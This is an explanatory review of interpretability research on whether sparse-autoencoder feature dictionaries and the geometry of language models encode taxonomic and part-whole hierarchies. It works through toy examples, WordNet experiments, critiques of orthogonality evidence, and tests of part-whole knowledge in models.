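# Can flat feature dictionaries represent part-whole and taxonomic hierarchies inside models?

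## What a flat feature dictionary is, and three things "represent" can mean

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions in the internal state of a neural network, where each direction ideally corresponds to one property of the input, such as mentioning a bird or being in French. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained neural networks compute, mostly build these dictionaries with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained on the internal state of a larger one. The lists are unordered, but a lot of knowledge is hierarchical. For example, a sparrow is a bird, a bird is an animal, and a wing is part of a bird. Whether an unordered list can represent such knowledge depends on what "represent" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

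### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at each token is a vector of d numbers, called the activation vector, where d is in the thousands for current models. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things.

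Feature dictionaries rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular: networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of activations. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself encodes, whether or not any tool has found it. If the features have directions d₁, d₂, … and are present with strengths f₁, f₂, …, then the activation vector x is roughly their weighted sum plus a constant offset b:

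x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

On any one input, most of the feature strengths are zero. The classic example of a concept acting as a direction is word arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender were a single direction.

How far the hypothesis holds is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange around a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. SAEs need an intermediate version to hold, in which enough of the interesting features are directions.

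A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent far more than d properties. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. It works because high-dimensional spaces contain an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. The drawback is interference, since one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, but this stays low as long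 as features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k of m features are present on any input, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store all m and read each one back with a linear formula. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the features can be read with a nonlinear method, fewer dimensions are enough, on the order of k log(m/k). So a model can store a feature as a direction even when no linear formula can recover the feature accurately.

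This linear formula is called a linear probe, and it directly checks whether a model encodes a chosen concept. A researcher collects activation vectors x, labels each one (bird or no bird), and fits a weight vector w and a threshold so that the weighted sum w·x is above the threshold for birds and below it for everything else. A probe can use all d dimensions, but someone has to choose the concept first, and a bad choice can miss what the model encodes. Lee and colleagues recount a case from a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

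### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE needs no labels and no choice of concept. In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z has n entries, usually many more than the d entries of x. Each entry is a latent. Its row of E decides when it fires, and its column of D is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction x̂. (Many papers call latents "features" too. Bolik, Stöpler and Artur Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, keep the words apart, and for good reason: a latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature of the model.)

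Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this quantity small, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which penalizes using many latents or using them strongly. Researchers hope the loss is lowest when the latents match the model's own features. The L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, and a lower L0 means a sparser code. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the L0 directly. They used this rule to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. A third variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU dictionaries for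 Google's open Gemma 3 models, with roughly 16,000 to a million latents and L0 targets from 10 to 150.

A toy model with three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose it encodes *animal* on the first axis with strength 3, *bird* on the second with strength 2, and *sparrow* on the third with strength 1, and suppose it only ever receives inputs about sparrows, eagles and dogs, equally often. A sparrow input then has the activation vector (3, 2, 1), an eagle input (3, 2, 0) and a dog input (3, 0, 0). Give the SAE one latent per axis and set b and c to zero. On a sparrow input z is (3, 2, 1) and the reconstruction is exact. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. A TopK version with k = 2 keeps only the 3 and the 2 and rebuilds (3, 2, 0), a squared error of 1, which happens to turn the sparrow into an eagle. (Real dictionaries have many more latents than dimensions. The toy has three of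 each only to keep the numbers small.)

### What makes a dictionary flat

For a sparrow input, the additive SAE above returns a list of index numbers with strengths. We can write this list as "animal 3, bird 2, sparrow 1" only because people name the latents afterwards, by looking at which inputs make each one fire.

A flat dictionary is an unordered list of latents with no stated relation between any two of them. The index numbers carry no information, because shuffling the latents of a trained SAE, along with the matching rows and columns, leaves its reconstructions exactly the same, as *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. The standard loss also has no term for how any two latents relate, and *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary training imposes no hierarchy. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder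 Phase Diagram* (2026) contrasts a flat dictionary with a "feature forest", in which the method also learns parent-child links.

Flatness is a property of the dictionary and implies nothing about the model. The model's concepts may be highly organised, but a flat dictionary has no way to record that organisation.

### Kinds and parts

The is-a relation holds between a kind and a more general kind. A concept's extension is the set of all things, or here all inputs, to which it applies. A sparrow is a bird because every input in the extension of *sparrow* is also in the extension of *bird*. *Bird* is the parent and *sparrow* the child. The relation runs only one way, and it chains. In WordNet, a database of English words that a Princeton group began building in 1985, a canary is a finch, a finch is a passerine, and so on up through bird and vertebrate to animal. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues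 (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, test for the relation by whether native speakers accept a sentence of the form "an x is a kind of y".

Part-whole has a different test sentence, "an x is a part of y", and a different logic. A wing is part of a bird, but a wing is not a bird. The extensions don't nest either: a text about aircraft wings may have no bird in it, and plenty of texts about birds never mention wings. Sometimes they nest by accident. Nearly every photograph with a feathered beak in it is a photograph of a bird, and a beak still isn't a kind of bird, so nested inputs are a sign of an is-a relation and no more than that. People mix the two relations up all the time. The psychology paper *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* complains that studies of class inclusion had often used part-whole pairs as examples. In SAE research, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do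 Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, treat both as hierarchies running from general to specific, and file *tennis racket* under *tennis*. (There are also several kinds of part-whole relation, which behave differently from one another.)

Two common shapes of hierarchy are the tree and the directed acyclic graph. In a tree, every concept except the topmost has exactly one parent, so only one path leads up from *sparrow* to *animal*. A directed acyclic graph also has arrows from parent to child and no loops, but a concept can have several parents. For example, *pet canary* belongs under both *canary* and *pet*, and *wing* is a part of birds, bats and aircraft.

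### Three questions in one

"A dictionary represents birds" can mean three things. In the reconstruction sense, the dictionary can rebuild the activation vectors of bird inputs. In the extension sense, it has a latent that fires on all bird inputs and on nothing else. In the relation sense, someone can learn from the dictionary that sparrows are birds and birds are animals.

The toy model shows how much these senses of "represent" can differ. Its additive dictionary has one latent per feature. A second dictionary, which works more like a lookup table, has one latent for each kind of input, with unit-length directions along (3, 2, 1), (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 0). An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute these latents. For example, the dog latent computes the first coordinate minus 1.5 times the second, which gives 3 on dogs and 0 on both kinds of bird.

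| Input | Activation | Latents active, additive dictionary | Latents active, lookup dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow | (3, 2, 1) | animal, bird, sparrow | sparrow |
| Eagle | (3, 2, 0) | animal, bird | eagle |
| Dog | (3, 0, 0) | animal | dog |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The lookup dictionary has an L0 of 1, compared with 2 for the additive one, and its loss on a sparrow is 0.37 instead of 0.6. It therefore does better on the training objective, even though it has no latent for *bird* or *animal*.

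Precision and recall measure that absence. A latent's precision for a concept is the share of the inputs it fires on that are cases of the concept, and its recall is the share of all cases of the concept on which it fires. As a detector of birds, the eagle latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half. The additive dictionary's animal latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of two thirds. Looking at only one of the two numbers can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave high marks to the explanation "stop", which covered every firing but also many uses of the word on which the unit did not fire.

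The toy model still encodes *bird*, since a linear probe that reads off the second coordinate finds every bird. Something similar happens in real networks. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on neutrino data, a linear probe predicted the error in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925 (1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing), but no single latent passed the validation criteria for the same concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review a comparison on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. They still defend SAEs as a way to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do.

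Good reconstruction is also weak evidence about extensions outside toy models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. Each SAE had exactly the right dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation and 100% is perfect. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost entirely the most frequent ones. That ought to favour *animal* over *sparrow*, if anything, but the features in this test occurred independently, with no parent-child relations. Hierarchy adds further difficulties, including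 feature absorption, where a general latent stops firing on some specific cases. Explained variance can also be a misleading measure of reconstruction itself. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in some models a single direction holds up to 99.9% of the variance, and that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the total while missing a third of the variance outside that direction.

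An SAE's design also limits which extensions its latents can have. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent always fires on one side of a flat boundary through activation space, so no such latent can exactly match a concept that lacks a boundary of this kind. The training data limits them too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. For example, a dictionary trained on texts whose only animals are birds can't reliably separate *animal* from *bird*.

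The relation is harder to recover, even when the extensions are perfect. In the additive dictionary, all three latents have a precision and recall of 1. But the dictionary's output for a sparrow gives only the strength of each latent, which doesn't distinguish "a sparrow is a bird" from "a bird is a sparrow", or from two unrelated things in the same sentence. To find the relation, someone has to run many inputs and count how often the latents are active together. Activation coverage is the share of a child's inputs on which the supposed parent is also active. Here the bird latent is active on every sparrow input, while the sparrow latent is active on only half of the bird inputs, so the asymmetry correctly identifies bird as the parent.

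With real dictionaries, the count can be badly wrong. Cao and colleagues found a latent with no discernible meaning that fired on 20% of their test tokens, and by this measure it was a perfect parent to most of the more selective latents they could interpret. The lookup dictionary gives us nothing to count, because no two of its latents ever fire together. Comparing directions helps only a little. The sparrow and eagle directions are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, but similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two concepts is a kind of the other. Even a flawless count would not show whether wings are part of birds, because a part can appear in inputs where its whole does not.

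## How is-a relations appear in the geometry of language models

A flat dictionary has no way to record that a sparrow is a bird, but the model itself may still encode it. Several groups have looked for is-a relations in the vectors of language models without using a dictionary. Most of the theory concerns the model's last step, where the mathematics is simplest.

To predict the next token, a language model uses a vector s for the text so far and an unembedding vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The dot product s·g(y) is the token's logit, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(s·g(y)). Adding a vector v to s changes each token's logit by v·g(y), so the odds between two tokens change only if v has different dot products with their unembedding vectors.

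### A child is its parent plus a refinement

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start by specifying what adding a concept's vector should do. Adding the vector for *animal*, for example, should make animal words more likely without changing anything else, including the relative odds of different kinds of animal. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would be a blend of *animal* and *mammal*.

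This requirement implies that every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. The common value also fixes the vector's length, so concepts can be added and subtracted as vectors rather than treated only as directions.

The condition for a parent and child follows:

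v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

The difference v(bird) − v(animal) is the direction from animals that aren't birds to birds. Adding the animal vector must not affect the choice between kinds of animals, so this difference is orthogonal to v(animal). The vector for a child concept is therefore its parent's vector plus an orthogonal refinement. By the same reasoning, the difference between two siblings' vectors is orthogonal to their parent's vector, and v(bird) − v(animal) is orthogonal to v(sparrow) − v(bird).

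In three dimensions, let *animal* be (3, 0, 0), *bird* (3, 2, 0) and *fish* (3, 0, 2). Then *bird* minus *animal* is (0, 2, 0), whose dot product with *animal* is zero. The vectors for *bird* and *fish* themselves are far from orthogonal. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 9/13, or about 0.69, because they share the animal part. Unembedding vectors that fit this arrangement look like this:

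| Token | Unembedding vector | Dot product with *animal* | With *bird* | With *fish* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eagle | (3, 2, −4.5) | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| trout | (3, −4.5, 2) | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| granite | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to the model's state raises the logits of "eagle" and "trout" by 9 each, so their relative odds don't change. Adding the bird vector raises only the logit of "eagle".

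Park and colleagues prove that if a model can assign any probabilities to a set of mutually exclusive categories, such as siblings in a taxonomy, the categories' vectors form a simplex, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Three siblings can't lie on one line, because moving along that line couldn't favour one of them without changing the odds between the other two. In the example, *bird* and *fish* are the ends of a segment, and adding a third sibling such as *mammal* would require a fourth dimension and turn the segment into a triangle.

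Park and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders may have trouble finding the separate latents people hope for, one each for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird*, because the three vectors point in similar directions. On their account, however, the parent and the refinements separate cleanly. The additive dictionary in the earlier toy model had latents for the parent and the refinements. Its "bird" latent pointed along (0, 2, 0), meaning roughly "a bird, given that it's an animal", and the full vector for *bird* was the sum of two latents.

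### The tests on WordNet

All these right angles depend on how we measure angles. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembedding vectors, which means shifting and stretching the space until the vectors average zero and vary equally in every direction. Whitening changes the angles, and without it the predicted orthogonality fails. Changing s to compensate leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so we can't determine from the model's behaviour which version of the space is right.

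They tested the account on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. For each concept, they collected the tokens that fall under it, fitted a vector to 70% of them, and tested it on the remaining 30%. The fitting method seeks a direction along which the concept's words have a high average and little spread. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored about 0. The vectors' success on words not used in the fitting is good evidence that they capture something about the categories.

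Next they added the difference between two parent concepts to the model's state. Moving from *plant* to *animal* raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed those of reptile words relative to mammal words by −0.06. For *fluid* to *solid*, the shift was 9.83, compared with 0.38 for a pair of concepts under *solid*. For *scientist* to *contestant*, it was 14.42, compared with −0.15 for a pair under *contestant*. Individual mammal and reptile word pairs did shift, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

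The change in the difference between the two logits is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between their unembedding vectors. This value is the same for any text, and one can compute it without running the network. The result therefore describes how the output vocabulary is arranged, rather than how the model processes text.

Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent and the refinement that leads to its child. It was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as predicted, and the same held for verbs and for the larger Llama-3-8B. (WordNet sometimes gives a concept several parents, and in those cases they used one of them.)

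### Right angles are cheap in high dimensions

A cosine near zero is weak evidence, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an average cosine of zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues centred a critique on this point in the forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They reran the original code on five made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories were orthogonal in the same way and also formed simplices, as did animal categories in an untrained matrix of random numbers.

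Their explanation is mostly about whitening. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the unembedding vectors exactly orthogonal, and then every hierarchy would satisfy the theorem, even a meaningless one. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, but with thousands of dimensions the vectors are still nearly orthogonal. Simplices are just as easy to get, because a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never falls between a few others.

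A four-word example shows the effect. Suppose that "eagle", "sparrow", "trout" and "dog" have orthogonal unit vectors, and that a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. *Bird* is then (½, ½, 0, 0) and *animal* is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The refinement, *bird* minus *animal*, is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with *animal* is zero. Four unrelated words with the same vectors would give the same result, because the child's words would still be among the parent's.

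Park and colleagues found this effect in their own data and give a version of the same derivation. The published version of their paper includes two controls relevant to the objection. In one, they paired each child with a random parent, and the cosine moved far from zero, so high dimensions alone don't explain the result. But shuffled unembedding vectors with the true WordNet lists still gave right angles, which is the four-word effect. In the other control, they broke the nesting of the lists by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that the sample for *bird* would include some words missing from the sample for *animal*. The cosine then fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones, probably because the vectors for real animal words share a component, so their average depends little on which words are sampled.

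The critics are right that orthogonality and simplices are weak evidence of hierarchy by themselves, and the most striking pictures in the original paper show those two things. The evidence for a real hierarchy comes from results that random vectors can't reproduce. One is the success on held-out words. Another is that siblings such as *bird* and *mammal* have similar vectors in the real model but not after shuffling. The similarity of parent and child, by contrast, partly survives shuffling because their word lists overlap.

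Another of the critics' examples is less convincing. They found that words for joy score around zero on the *sadness* axis, and objected that opposites should score negative. But on Park and colleagues' account, every word outside a category should score zero, so the disagreement is about whether that is a useful way to set up the space. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) supports the critics on this point. It compares the angles between semantic directions in model embeddings with the correlations between the same properties in human ratings, and finds a correlation of 0.76. Mild departures from right angles thus seem to carry meaning, and a transformation that pushes all directions towards orthogonality risks removing it.

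### Co-occurrence as the source of the geometry

Even if the hierarchy is really there, it need not come from anything the model does with hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. Their starting point is the matrix

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

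where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together in a short window of text, and P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the single words. The entry is 0 when two words meet as often as chance would predict and 1 when they meet three times as often, and it can never exceed 2. Older methods such as word2vec, which learns one vector per word from the words around it, approximately factorise a matrix like this one. The dot product of two word vectors then roughly equals the corresponding entry of M.

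Nava and Wyart computed M from English Wikipedia and compared it with distance in WordNet, counted in steps along the tree. On average the entries fall off with distance d roughly as

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

so each further step cuts the value by about 70%. They call f the kernel. The theory then assumes that M depends on nothing except tree distance, and that the kernel is positive and decreasing.

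Two theorems describe the principal components of the resulting word vectors, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first theorem shows that for a regular binary tree, in which every branching has two equal sides, the components can always be chosen to be of two kinds. In the first kind, a word's score depends only on its depth in the tree. The second kind contrasts the two sides of a single branching and gives every word outside that branching a score of zero. This follows from symmetry, because swapping the two sides of a branching leaves every distance in the tree unchanged.

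The second theorem orders the components by size. The largest component gives all words the same sign. Among the leading contrasts, those for bigger subtrees are at least as large as those for smaller ones, so the broad divisions of the taxonomy come before the fine ones.

Suppose a small taxonomy has *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, then *flower* and *tree* under *plant* and *bird* and *fish* under *animal*. With the fitted kernel, the same-sign component has an eigenvalue of about 3.5. The contrast between plants and animals is next at 2.7, followed by bird against fish and flower against tree at 1.8 each. Because the last two are tied, real data may show mixtures of them, such as a component that separates birds and flowers from fish and trees.

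This was tested with word2vec-style vectors built directly from the main components of M, and thousands of 15-word binary trees sampled from WordNet. The measure was how closely the space spanned by the leading components of the real vectors matched the space spanned by the predicted ones. Across many different parts of WordNet, the match was well above the level found after shuffling the words. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B also matched, although the theory had not been fitted to them. A stricter control that only rearranged the words within each tree led to the same conclusion.

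Then they ran Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted kernel. The cosines between parents and refinements clustered near zero, as in Gemma, and moved away from zero when the parents were shuffled. So a two-parameter formula and WordNet can produce the same pattern without a language model. The match isn't perfect, because this theory predicts only approximate right angles even without noise, whereas Park and colleagues derive exact ones.

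I think this account explains the geometry of the output layer better than the functional account does. It covers the same observations with fewer assumptions about what the model is for, and it also correctly predicts the pattern in simple word vectors.

The analysis is limited because it excludes words with several competing senses, and its exact theorems require regular trees, which WordNet mostly lacks. Even if the arrangement comes from word statistics, the model may still use it later.

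The co-occurrence can also be indirect. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply the same theory to the months, which language models arrange in a circle. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words vary with the time of year and carry the same information. If taxonomies work similarly, "sparrow" and "bird" could end up close together without often sharing a sentence, since both appear with words like "nest" and "feathers".

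But tree distance is symmetric, so an entry of M, like a cosine similarity, can't show which of two concepts is more general. In Park and colleagues' tests, the direction comes from WordNet, which lists the words under each concept. Both studies check the geometry against a known hierarchy rather than using it to discover an unknown one.

### Inside the model

Models use the unembedding vectors only at the last step, and SAEs usually work on the layers before it. When Nava and Wyart fed single words such as "Animal" to Gemma and a small Llama model and looked at the middle layer, the predicted pattern was much weaker than in the unembedding vectors, though still above the shuffled baselines.

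Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested whether pairs of words that are similar in one language model are also similar in another. Across 23 models from six families, agreement stayed above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most pairs of models at matching depths. The models agreed much less with word2vec and GloVe, which are both based on co-occurrence, and scrambling the contexts reduced the agreement between language models. The study wasn't about taxonomies, and it doesn't contradict Nava and Wyart, whose theory concerns fixed word vectors, but it suggests that their explanation, based on simple co-occurrence, covers only part of what happens in the middle layers. Context also moved each word in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation, so a single fixed vector for *bird*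 is at best an approximation.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of hierarchies in the middle layers, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied four Llama and Qwen models on organisms, people, organisations, research topics and places. The places are part-whole cases, such as Osaka and Japan. For each level of each hierarchy, they fitted a linear map that approximates how the model gets from a child's vector to its parent's. Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction that its children should share. They then tested, on branches left out of the fitting, whether a child's vector had its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction.

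In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 72% of organisms and 89% of people when the model already knew the answer. Some errors were odd, such as placing dolphins correctly among the cetaceans but then among the fish one level up. The useful information took up only about 150–250 of the several thousand dimensions.

Sakata and colleagues also report that the hierarchies have similar shapes in different domains, with an average distance of 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and ordinary nouns. That comparison is hard to interpret because they applied the fitted maps to the points for the hierarchies but not to those for the ordinary nouns.

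Their interventions ran the model, unlike the calculation on the output vocabulary. At every layer, they subtracted the true parent's direction from the child's vector and added another parent's direction, then checked whether the model now ranked the new parent above the true one. This worked 57% of the time for organisms in Llama 3.1 8B. The same method made the model classify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but not LeBron James as a tennis player.

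The method often identified the right parent but failed to change the model's answer. Directions fitted on one domain still identified parents fairly well in many others, but interventions with them mostly failed. In Qwen3 14B, on a set of organisms familiar to all four models, the method identified the right parent 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. A hierarchy can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations along directions that have little influence on its behavior. Even a successful intervention shows only that a direction affects which parent the model names when asked. Showing that the model computes with the hierarchy would require changing whether it treats something as a bird and finding that its other conclusions change to match, such as whether the thing has wings or lays eggs.

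## Part-whole relations and how far models encode them

Is-a links and part-whole links can be combined in one inference, but they support different conclusions. If sparrows are birds and birds have wings, then sparrows have wings. In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, Morton Winston, Roger Chaffin and Douglas Herrmann (1987) point out that if wings are parts of birds and birds are creatures, then wings are parts of creatures, but it doesn't follow that wings are creatures. Facts about a kind generally apply to its subkinds, but facts about a whole need not apply to its parts. For example, birds lay eggs and so do sparrows, but wings don't.

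Part-whole and taxonomic hierarchies can look identical when drawn as arrows. Nothing is a proper part of itself, two things can't be proper parts of each other, and on most accounts parthood is transitive, so a feather that is part of a wing is also part of the bird. The is-a relation has the same three properties. An arrow from *wing* to *bird* therefore needs a label to show which conclusions it supports.

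English isn't a reliable guide to the label. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, note that "Mary has a son" has the same form as "the car has a wheel", and that people can say "the dog is part of the mammals" when they mean an is-a relation. Even the genuine cases differ from one another. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann distinguish six kinds using three yes-or-no properties:

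| Kind | Example | Function fixes the part's position | Part resembles the whole | Part is separable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component of an object | handle, cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member of a collection | tree, forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion of a mass | slice, pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel, bike | no | no | no |
| Feature of an activity | paying, shopping | yes | no | no |
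| Place in an area | Everglades, Florida | no | yes | no |

Part-whole relations differ in type, since a wing is a component of a bird but a sparrow is a member of a flock. Whether there are six types isn't settled. In *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations*, Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston (1988) asked people to sort examples and found three major types.

### When a part of a part isn't a part

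A hand is part of a musician and a musician is part of an orchestra, but the hand isn't part of the orchestra. Maria Keet gives this example in *Part-Whole Relations*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter. "Part of" changes meaning between the two links, because the hand is a component of the musician while the musician is a member of the orchestra. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* gives an example of such a failure for each of the 15 pairings of two different kinds of part-whole relation. For example, a handle is part of a spoon and a spoon is part of eating soup, but a handle isn't part of eating soup. The chain from feather to wing to bird works because both links are between a component and its whole.

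Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann also claim that parthood always chains within a single kind. This is hard to test, because they sometimes treat a failure to chain as evidence that two kinds are involved. For example, they find it odd to call a refrigerator part of a house, although it is part of the kitchen and the kitchen is part of the house. They conclude that a kitchen must be a place in a house, not a component of it. The linguist D. A. Cruse instead explained some difficult cases by proposing that parthood doesn't carry across an attachment. On this account, fingers aren't part of an arm because the hand is attached to the arm.

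Whichever explanation is right, a dictionary that stores part-whole links must also record what kind of part-whole relation each link represents. If it records that sparrows are birds and that birds are animals, we can infer that sparrows are animals without storing that fact separately. The same inference is safe for part-whole links only if we know the kind of each link.

### Why co-activation can't identify parts

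Activation coverage can at least suggest an is-a link, but for parts it can be wrong in both directions. Suppose that a dictionary has perfect latents for five concepts, and that its *bird* latent fires on 200 passages of some collection of text. The other four might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Latent | Passages | Of these, *bird* is active on | Coverage | True relation to *bird* |
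| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sparrow | 40 | 40 | 100% | kind |
| beak | 20 | 20 | 100% | part |
| nest | 50 | 45 | 90% | neither |
| wing | 100 | 60 | 60% | part |

Judged by coverage, *beak* looks exactly like a kind of bird. *Wing* has lower coverage than *nest* because 40 of its passages are about aircraft, even though a wing is part of a bird and a nest isn't. Counting how many bird passages mention wings doesn't help either, since only 60 of the 200 do, and the birds in the other 140 also have wings.

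Images cause the opposite problem. Vision models usually divide a picture into small patches. If a *bird* latent fires on every patch that the bird occupies, it also fires on every patch of the bird's wing. In a collection of bird photographs, *wing* would then have 100% coverage and be mistaken for a kind of bird.

### What language models know about parts

Proietti and Lenci tested Llama-2-7b, its chat version and GPT-4, all of which are now old. They took their part-whole pairs from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations, and from lists of properties that 725 people gave for everyday things.

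For each pair, the model was asked a question such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" and, if it answered correctly, the reverse, "Is the car a part of the wheel?" It passed only if it answered both correctly. On the ConceptNet pairs, GPT-4 passed 69% of the time with questions and 66% with true-or-false statements. The Llama models scored around chance or well below it. Some of GPT-4's failures may have nothing to do with the direction of the relation, because a model also fails if it rejects the original pair, and many of ConceptNet's parts are obscure.

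The models did much better when asked to list an object's parts. Manual checks of a sample found that 97.5% of GPT-4's parts and 92.9% of the Llama chat model's were correct. But when Proietti and Lenci turned these lists into new test pairs, GPT-4 passed only 81% when they were phrased as questions and 75% when they were phrased as statements, and the Llama chat model failed on most of its own parts. A few errors in the lists confused parts with examples. For "temple", the models listed Hagia Sophia and Luxor, which are examples of temples.

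Prompts can underestimate what a model has learned, so the next test compared the probabilities that the two Llama models assigned to sentences such as "The wheel is a part of the car" and to the same sentences with the nouns swapped. The models assigned a higher probability to the correct order for about 75% of pairs. For nonsense pairs such as a zebra and a table, they were near chance, as expected. But "zebra" and "table" both name whole objects, so this baseline doesn't rule out that a model could pass the real test just by assigning higher probability to part-like words such as "wheel" before "is a part of", without encoding what wheels belong to. Mismatched pairs such as "wheel" and "zebra" would have been a better control.

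### Is there a "part of" direction?

If parthood were a direction in the way that gender seems to be, the step from *car* to *wheel* would be roughly parallel to the step from *bird* to *wing*. An earlier study by Park, Choe and Veitch looked for such directions for 27 relations, and part-whole was the only one that failed, but it used just 13 pairs of very different kinds. Proietti and Lenci repeated the test with 1,742 pairs, using the vectors at the input and output of the Llama models. They whitened the vectors and computed the average difference

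v(part of) = average of [v(part) − v(whole)]

leaving out the pair under test each time. They then took the dot product of this direction with the left-out pair's own difference.

Depending on the model and layer, 69–73% of the pairs had a positive dot product, compared with about half by chance. Only 10–14% had a higher dot product than every random pair. There is some shared direction, but it's weak.

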